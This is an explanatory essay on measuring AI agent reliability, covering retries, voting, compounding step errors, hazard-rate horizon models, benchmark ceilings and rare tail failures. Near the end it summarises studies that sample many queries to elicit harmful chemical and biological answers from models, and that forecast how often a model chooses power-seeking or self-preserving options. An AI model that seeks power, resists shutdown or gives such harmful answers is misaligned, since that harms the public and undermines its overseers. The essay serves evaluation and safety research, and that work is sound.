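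Telling an agent to check its own work may not help much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions had little effect on how agents checked their answers, while a dedicated checking tool changed their behaviour substantially.

Retries can also be riskier in real use than in a benchmark. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent had left a change it should not have made, such as an update to the wrong record. In a live system, that change would still be there when the next attempt began.

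### Voting and choosing among attempts

Voting doesn't require a way to check answers. The user runs the system several times and takes the most common answer, which works when correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If a system has a 50% chance of success on each of five independent attempts and its wrong answers are all different, two correct answers are enough to win the vote, and it gets at least two 81% of the time. If its wrong answers are all the same, it needs three correct answers, and the vote is right 50% of the time, no better than a single attempt. On a task where the system has a 30% chance per attempt and always makes the same mistake, voting lowers its success rate to 16%.

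Real agents repeat their mistakes to some extent. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on the same task in a successor to τ-bench. On one measure of agreement, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs 0.40, so failed runs varied more but still had much in common. One small model failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks on every run, and agreement between its runs predicted success worse than chance.

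A person or a second AI can also choose the best of several attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often treat pass@k as an upper bound on success with repeated attempts. A perfect judge would reach that bound, though no judge can help when every attempt has failed. Choosing at random would do no better than a single attempt.

### Changing the system instead

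Consistent failures call for a different model, better information or different tools. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, about 65% of failures came from goals that the same system failed in all three runs. Among five systems tested with the same software, there were 425 cases in which a system failed a goal in all three runs. In 305 of those cases, another of the five completed the goal at least once. The five systems failed all 15 attempts on only 24 of the 192 goals.

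Switching models could therefore fix many failures that retries with the same model are unlikely to fix. The 305 cases probably overstate this benefit somewhat, because a system with a 20% chance on a goal fails three times in a row about half the time. Adding copies of the same model helps less. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates. Two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on only 1% if their failures were independent, but on 10% if they failed on the same tasks.

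Wiedmann and colleagues found that agents' scores on four scientific tasks depended more on how much information the agents had than on the size of their model or the time limit. Most of the tasks required finding and running a specialist AI model, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. What the agents knew about the specialist model ranged from nothing to a full recipe.

### How much of the variation is random

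Statisticians describe the difference between random and consistent failure by splitting the variance of the results. One part comes from differences between tasks, and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. The share that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 for the random system and 1 for the consistent system. If p is the average success rate and each run either passes or fails, then

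intraclass correlation = (pass^2 − p²) / (p(1−p))

This works because pass^2 is the average of q², and subtracting the square of the average q leaves the variance of q between tasks. On *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass^2 of 60%, which gives a correlation of about 0.58, and GPT-6 Astra had a pass^2 of 29%, which gives about 0.39. The rough thirds METR reported for GPT-5 correspond to a correlation of 0.67.

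*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar values for GPT-5 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Over 64 runs of each question, correlations ranged across difficulty levels from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5 and from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 6.6% with GPT-4o to 44.2% with GPT-5, and the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.63.

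Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher correlation as a sign of greater reliability, but it also rises when a system fails the same questions every time. The choice of questions affects it too, because if a system is about equally likely to answer every question correctly, the correlation is low even when that likelihood is 95%.

Other studies seem to disagree about how much randomness there is, largely because they divide up the variance differently. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54% of the variance in their agents' scores to repeating a run with identical settings. They compared this with the effect of changing the settings, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues compared it with differences between questions. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of reasoning tests, repeat runs account for only about 1% of the variance. That figure covers run-to-run shifts in the score of a whole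 benchmark, in which good and bad luck on individual questions largely cancel out. Luck on individual questions is part of the roughly 25% of the variance that the study leaves unexplained.

*ReasonBENCH* also found that much of the variance came from particular systems doing unusually well or badly on particular questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. In results from 22 agent benchmarks, changing the scaffold could alter which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score. A model that always fails a task with one scaffold might therefore solve it with another. But few combinations of model, scaffold and task had more than one run, so the study couldn't separate the effects of particular combinations from chance.

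Single runs are common partly because they are an efficient way to measure an average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise between repeated runs of the same questions from the noise due to a limited sample of questions. Repeating the questions more times reduces only the first. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical variances, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over 10 tasks. An evaluator who wants only a precise average should therefore use as many tasks as possible and run each once, but then can't tell whether the system would fail the same tasks again.

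## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability q^n. Setting q^n equal to a success threshold s and taking logarithms gives the longest chain of steps the agent can complete at that threshold:

longest chain = ln(s) / ln(q)

| Success threshold | Steps at 99% accuracy per step | Steps at 99.5% accuracy per step |
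|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.0 | 138.3 |
| 80% | 22.2 | 44.5 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate per step and doubles the number of steps an agent can chain together at any success threshold s, because s cancels out of the ratio between the two chain lengths. If agents worked this way, the choice of threshold would affect their measured ability but not their measured rate of improvement.

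Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A gain of half a percentage point is hard to notice on a one-step test, but it can double the length of task an agent can finish. The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions only for illustration, then tested whether step accuracy stays constant.

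### Long chains of easy steps

In their main experiment, the model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Apart from the two smallest models, every model in the first round of tests was almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

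Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the conversation alone reduced it somewhat. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when it sees its own earlier ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with long, correct histories but still did worse after mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not do worse after mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

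Reasoning also helped when the model received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the q^n formula, this works out to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. These steps are far simpler than most real work.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether errors become more frequent as a run goes on. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 entries and scored the parts of each step separately. The model numbered 8,000 entries without a counting error, and its error rate on processing the current entry stayed roughly level. Its error rate on spotting repeated entries rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Some of that rise came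 from the experiment's design, because repeats spaced 150 or 300 steps apart can only appear late. The model did not miss more of the closely spaced repeats as the run went on.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on synthetic tasks. The q^n curve, which assumes the same accuracy q at each of n steps, fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Within long runs, however, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A good fit to q^n is therefore weak evidence that step accuracy is constant. In a task that required following a chain of links with a search tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. With 16 links, it would have succeeded 76% of the time if its step accuracy had stayed constant, but it succeeded 13% of the time.

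In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, Qwen3 30B also did worse than the formula q^n predicts. It succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. But the average success rate over all ten models did not fall between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%).

The newest models still do worse on tasks with more steps. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, so the rate of decline depends on both the model and the tools around it.

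### Recovering from mistakes

The q^n formula also leaves out repairs. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. The longest chain it can complete half the time then grows from 69 steps to about 690. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as moving between a clean state, a contaminated state after an error, and irreversible failure. In that model, success on long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

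The same paper reports that across 2,518 runs in one dataset, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In another set of repeated runs, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would also be unusual. Serval tested recovery directly by adding 10 to the model's counter partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

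Shortening the history helps only if the agent keeps the right information. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested conversations of 100 turns. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when models saw the full history, but held up when they instead saw a summary verified by a separate program. Mittal kept only a carried-over state and the recent turns, and success then fell faster with length. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning used invented histories with no outside environment. When an agent has made a mistake in real files or databases, deleting it from the history leaves it in the files or databases, and the agent may then do worse because it no longer knows about it.

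### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures progress through a task in minutes of human working time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, like a radioactive atom, which gives

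success(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

The 50% horizon, h50, is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests this happens because a long task contains many subtasks and the agent has to pass all of them.

The horizon at any threshold p is h50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h50 is the 50% horizon. The table gives each horizon as a fraction of h50, and how long it takes to reach today's h50.

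| Success threshold | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/690 | 66 months | 34 months |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

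Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit was better for some agents and worse for others, and Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is about 4, while a constant hazard predicts 3.1. That difference could easily have been noise, but the ratio was above 4 for every OpenAI model from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even if the 80% horizons are somewhat too short, a gap this consistent suggests that agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

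### A hazard that falls as the task goes on

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^κ)

If the shape parameter κ is 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard curve. Each doubling of the time already spent on a task multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), so the hazard falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

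Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. When κ is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Larger models had a lower hazard throughout, but Hamilton found no relation between κ and model size.

Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. A κ below 1 means that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, which a low κ would explain, but an estimated κ similar to that of other models.

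The data do not clearly favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven models, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR also found that the two curves predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. The curves give similar predictions between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies.

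For METR's human contractors, Hamilton got a κ of about 0.37, which means that the hazard falls by about a third with each doubling of elapsed time. Ord had already noticed in METR's charts that the contractors' success rate was still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would have reduced it to about 6%. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. They may also be better at correcting errors. But the human curve combines people of different ability, so it would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard, because the weaker ones would drop out of the successes as tasks got longer.

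### Whether the hazard really falls within a task

Differences between tasks can produce the same illusion as differences between people. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, and that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 8 hours on the easy ones. The hazard is constant within each task. On very short tasks, the average hazard is about 1.2% per minute. By the two-hour mark, the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, so the tasks it has not yet failed are mostly easy, and the average hazard is 0.3% per minute. Someone who saw only the combined success rates might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

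Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. METR's tasks do seem to be mixed in this way, since GPT-5 tended to fail the same tasks on every run. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks. Any Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. The same is true of METR's logistic curve when its slope is 1 or less.

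Repeated runs help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls, the two successes are less likely than the one, and if it rises they are more likely. A constant hazard would also make the 50% horizon for four successes in a row four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which is consistent with a rising hazard.

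In the main analyses, Zhao found no statistically clear evidence that any model's hazard fell within tasks. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the results pointed to a rising hazard. On version 1.1, this result depended on which tasks Zhao included. With only the tasks that METR had timed people on, there was no clear rise for any of the ten strongest models.

Zhao's test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also treats a long task as a short one that continues longer. If long tasks are harder for AI throughout than the time humans take on them suggests, the test would find a rising hazard even if agents did not become less reliable as they worked. To settle whether they do, researchers would need to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

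The mixture explanation fits the other evidence better than improving error recovery does. It is consistent with Mittal's finding that step accuracy fell during long runs, and with the agents that kept repeating their mistakes. Recovery alone would not make the hazard fall over time, because an agent that repairs nine errors in ten throughout a task has a lower but roughly constant hazard. The hazard would fall only if recovery improved during the task or if the early part were the most dangerous, for example because the agent might misunderstand the instructions.

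The difference matters for high thresholds. In the invented example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on easy tasks of up to 7 minutes, but on tasks picked at random it does so only on those of up to 49 seconds. A user who can recognise the easy tasks can therefore rely on the agent for much longer work than the combined curve suggests. If the hazard instead fell over the course of every task, sorting tasks would not help.

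### Extending the curve to 99%

GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes show how much the choice of curve matters. A constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, so it can pass through the 50% point but not the 80% point as well. Its 99% horizon is

137 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 137 × 0.0145 ≈ 2 minutes

The other curves can pass through both points. The logistic needs a slope of 0.81, and the Weibull needs a κ of ln(0.322)/ln(25/137), or 0.67, where 0.322 is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5). They give these horizons:

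| Success threshold | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 34 hours | 14 hours |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The two curves that match both measured points give 90% horizons only about a minute apart, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately to all of a model's results, because the curves then need not share an 80% horizon. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

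Errors in the measured points matter at least as much as the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, with the 50% horizon fixed, the 99% horizon is proportional to the 80% horizon raised to the power 3.3 (ln(99)/ln(4)). METR roughly estimates that noise in the human times makes 80% horizons about a fifth too short. Raising GPT-5's 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 30 would raise its 99% horizon from 29 seconds to 54. Zhao's fit to the original suite gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11 instead of 0.81. With the same 50% horizon, that slope would give a logistic 99% horizon of about 2 minutes 10 seconds, slightly longer than the constant-hazard figure.

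A single smooth curve may also not describe tasks of all lengths. METR's tasks of a few seconds are single decisions, while the longer ones require an agent to work through many steps. GPT-5's 80% horizon also lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. To allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, METR tried a curve that caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which means it has no 99.9% horizon.

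Extrapolating the Weibull curve to high reliability can give badly wrong results. For skilled contractors, a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and Hamilton's κ of 0.37 imply 99% reliability only on tasks that take them 0.06 seconds or less, which is too little time to read a task's instructions.

For GPT-5, extrapolation suggests a 90% horizon of very roughly 10 to 20 minutes and a 99% horizon between several seconds and a few minutes. These estimates are precise enough to conclude that its 99% horizon was dozens or hundreds of times shorter than its 50% horizon, but not to tell whether it could reliably do a one-minute task. Estimates of the 99.9% horizon depend too much on which curve is fitted to be useful.

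The choice of curve affects forecast dates less than it affects horizon estimates. The constant-hazard and Weibull estimates of GPT-5's 99% horizon differ by a factor of about eight. That is three doublings, or about 11 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. This holds only if the curve keeps its shape as models improve, which the data are too noisy to confirm.

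## Can a success rate of 99% or more be measured?

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks. If its true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The agent therefore has to complete about 300 tasks in a row before the evaluator can say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. For any failure rate f,

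tasks needed with no failures = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

A single failure raises the number by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent that fails one task in 200 has half the allowed failure rate, but it would succeed at all 299 tasks only 22% of the time.

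Running the same tasks many times is a poor substitute for running more tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If an evaluator picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 37% chance that the agent can do all 100, and then all 3,000 runs succeed. METR's data are closer to this case than to independent runs. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption behind METR's fit "certainly wrong", but add that the fitted curves may still be right.

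Similar tasks cause the same problem. METR's 228 tasks come from 79 families of related tasks. If an agent completed all 228 and the tasks were independent, the evaluator could rule out a failure rate above 1.3%. If tasks in the same family always passed or failed together, there would be only 79 independent trials, and the evaluator could only rule out a failure rate above 3.7%. Both limits also apply to the average failure rate over tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, which is not enough to locate a horizon.

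### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon requires estimating the success rate in each range of task lengths. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per range. Its original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*. If each range covered one doubling of task length, spanning one second to 30 hours would take about 5,000 tasks.

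METR could leave out most long tasks, because 99% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons. But METR says very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to get reliable human times for them. The tasks also have to be diverse, because an agent may be reliable on most kinds of work and fail on one kind that the suite leaves out.

High thresholds also make the result more sensitive to a few odd failures. When METR fits a reliability curve, each failure on a task with predicted success rate p adds a penalty of −ln(1−p), which is 0.7 at 50% and 6.9 at 99.9%. One failure on a very easy task can therefore add as much penalty as ten failures near the 50% horizon. The penalties are largest at the high-success end of the curve, where the 99% horizon lies.

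People make mistakes on easy tasks too. METR capped one of its alternative curves at 99.5%, based loosely on research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. At the higher failure rate, people would only just reach a 99% threshold even on trivial tasks.

### The ceiling

A test's ceiling is the highest success rate it allows. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%. METR points out that its estimate of the 99% horizon would then be zero for every model, and says that far fewer than 1% of the tasks in a usable test could be faulty.

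A ceiling affects lower thresholds as well. Suppose a share c of tasks at every length is sound, and an agent's success on those tasks follows METR's logistic curve, with 50% horizon h50 and slope b. Its overall success rate at length t is c / (1 + (t/h50)^b). Setting this equal to a threshold p and solving for t gives

horizon at threshold p = h50 × ((c−p)/p)^(1/b)

If p is greater than c, there is no solution, so the agent has no horizon at that threshold. The table shows the formula's results for an agent whose horizons would match GPT-5's if every task were sound.

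| Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 98% | 130 minutes | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | none |
| 90% | 104 minutes | 11 minutes | none | none |
| 75% | 59 minutes | none | none | none |

In the last row, a quarter of the tasks at every length are impossible. No system has an 80% horizon on such a test, however able it is, so someone who looked only at that threshold would see no progress. The measured 50% horizon is less than half as long as it should be, but it still doubles whenever h50 doubles, so its growth rate is correct.

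METR's usual curve always approaches 100% on short tasks, so it would produce an 80% horizon even from this test, and that number would be an artefact of the fit. To notice the problem, an evaluator has to look at the actual success rates on the shortest tasks. Evaluators can also have careful experts attempt the same tasks to find out how many anyone can complete.

The number of faulty questions in a test is often unclear. Estimates vary widely for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answer key with OpenAI o3's answers to 1,000 questions and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% in all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K questions invalid, compared with 2% of the maths questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

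An invalid question does not always lower the highest score a model can reach. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025, which would have been impossible if 42% of the questions had unusable answer keys. Most of the questions that the review rejected must have flaws that still let a model guess the expected answer.

### Errors that remain after cleaning

When models reach 90% or 95% on a test, researchers often assume that the remaining errors come from flaws in the test and move on to something harder. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on 15 older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Some answer keys were wrong. One,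 for example, gave the number of bags as 2, although the question began by stating that there were 14. They corrected the wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

The cleaned question sets, called platinum benchmarks, keep 3,000 of 3,662 questions. More than half of the rejected questions came from a single set about images. The cleaned version of GSM8K omits 26 of 300 questions and corrects one answer in the key.

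Cleaning removed many of the apparent errors, but not all. On SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the original errors were real. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

The most reliable of the 24 models was OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting. On the 14 text benchmarks it made 13 errors in 2,752 questions, a success rate of 99.5%. But ten of the errors were on two benchmarks, where its success rate was about 97%. It made no errors on the 273 SVAMP questions, but even with a perfect score, 273 questions are slightly too few to show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate on such problems was below 1%.

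Some of the failures were highly specific. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up division results that were already whole numbers, including on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number. A test with no questions of these kinds would have missed both faults, however many other questions it contained. This supports METR's insistence on diverse tasks.

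The paper's scores only cover models available up to January 2025, which are far behind today's. Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models generally made fewer errors, so current models would probably make fewer still. The size of that reduction matters a great deal at this level, because going from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine errors in ten. Answering all 3,000 questions correctly would be just about enough to demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1% on that mix of questions. The benchmarks include no coding or tool use, so the result would be weak evidence of how reliable agents are.

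The cleaned sets may also still contain faulty questions, because the researchers did not inspect questions where every model agreed with the key. Harder tests are more difficult to clean. Vendrow and colleagues expect that cleaning tests in advanced subjects will require expensive experts, and agreement between models can't replace them. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that models which all reject a key may share a gap in their knowledge. Its researchers checked by hand three suspect questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one.

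### Whether the trend would look similar at 99%

METR expects a similar trend at 99% because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human task times from how AI models perform, provides some separate support. It found a doubling time of about six months at both thresholds, with the best models completing tasks that take humans about two hours at 50% reliability and 40 minutes at 80%. But BRIDGE averages success over groups of 15 tasks, and a single failure lowers a group's success rate to 93%, so this method reveals little about 99%.

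The 99% horizon is also more sensitive to the slope than the 80% horizon, so a change in slope too small to notice at 80% could considerably alter the 99% horizon's growth.

A greater difficulty is that agents may fail easy tasks for different reasons than hard ones. An agent that can't solve a long problem lacks some ability, but one that fails a one-minute task may have misread the instructions or lost its connection to a tool, which could happen on a task of any length. Such errors put a ceiling on the success rate an agent can achieve, just as faulty tasks put one on the rate a test can measure, and the same formula applies.

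Suppose an agent slips on 2% of tasks at every length. It has no 99% horizon, and getting better at long tasks will not give it one. If later models slip on only 0.9% of tasks, they will have a very short 99% horizon. Reducing slips to 0.5% would then make that horizon about seven times longer, assuming a slope like GPT-5's, even if the 50% horizon hardly changes. The 99% trend could therefore show no progress for years and then rise sharply. METR's expectation is reasonable if slips become rarer at the same pace as hard tasks become easier, but nobody has measured whether they do.

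### Failures that ordinary tests miss

A tail failure is too rare to show up in ordinary testing, but frequent or serious enough to matter in use. An agent that fails one task in 100,000 has a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 test tasks without a failure. If people then give it a million tasks a day, it fails about ten of them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people now use these models so much that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent after release.

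Average scores hide such failures and give every failure the same weight. Suppose an agent makes a $100 mistake once in 1,000 tasks and deletes a $10 million database once in a million tasks. The smaller mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per task and the deletions cost $10, so the deletions account for 99% of the expected loss but change the success rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report rare failures and their severity alongside averages. They suggest borrowing accelerated testing from engineering, in which testers stress a system, for example with hostile inputs or injected errors, to find severe failures sooner. However, the failure rate under stress is not the rate in normal use. They also point out that incident reports rarely include the number of tasks the system had completed, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often.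 When a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, it has to retest whatever the change may have affected, so the results of a 3,000-task test may not stay valid for long.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict harmful answers from tests too small to contain any. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A normal test records only whether the model gave one. A model that almost always refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying.

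The more queries people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line near the top. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor.

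Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 (10^-6) chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor again, to 2.67, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 460. One more such step gives about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

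To test this method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without waiting for the model to produce it.

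The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates of risk are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

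Jones and colleagues also ran a test that counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information, not just one exact sentence. This required sampling up to 500 answers per query, so they ran it on only one small model. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model different standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but answers to such questions may not match what a model does in real work.

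The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send after release. This assumption may not hold, because attackers change their queries when the first ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts are also based on only ten queries, and another sample could give a different line. The researchers checked the forecasts on query sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Companies would need to extrapolate much further, to billions of queries.

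### Estimating rarer events

With ordinary sampling, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion attempts, on average, to appear once. In 2026, several groups have worked on estimating very small probabilities more efficiently, mostly for a single model and a clearly defined event. Jones and colleagues study risk that varies between queries.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered copy of a model that produces the event much more often. It then corrects for the alteration with importance sampling, which weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the original would produce an output once in a billion attempts and the copy produces it once in a hundred, each appearance counts as one ten-millionth of an event.

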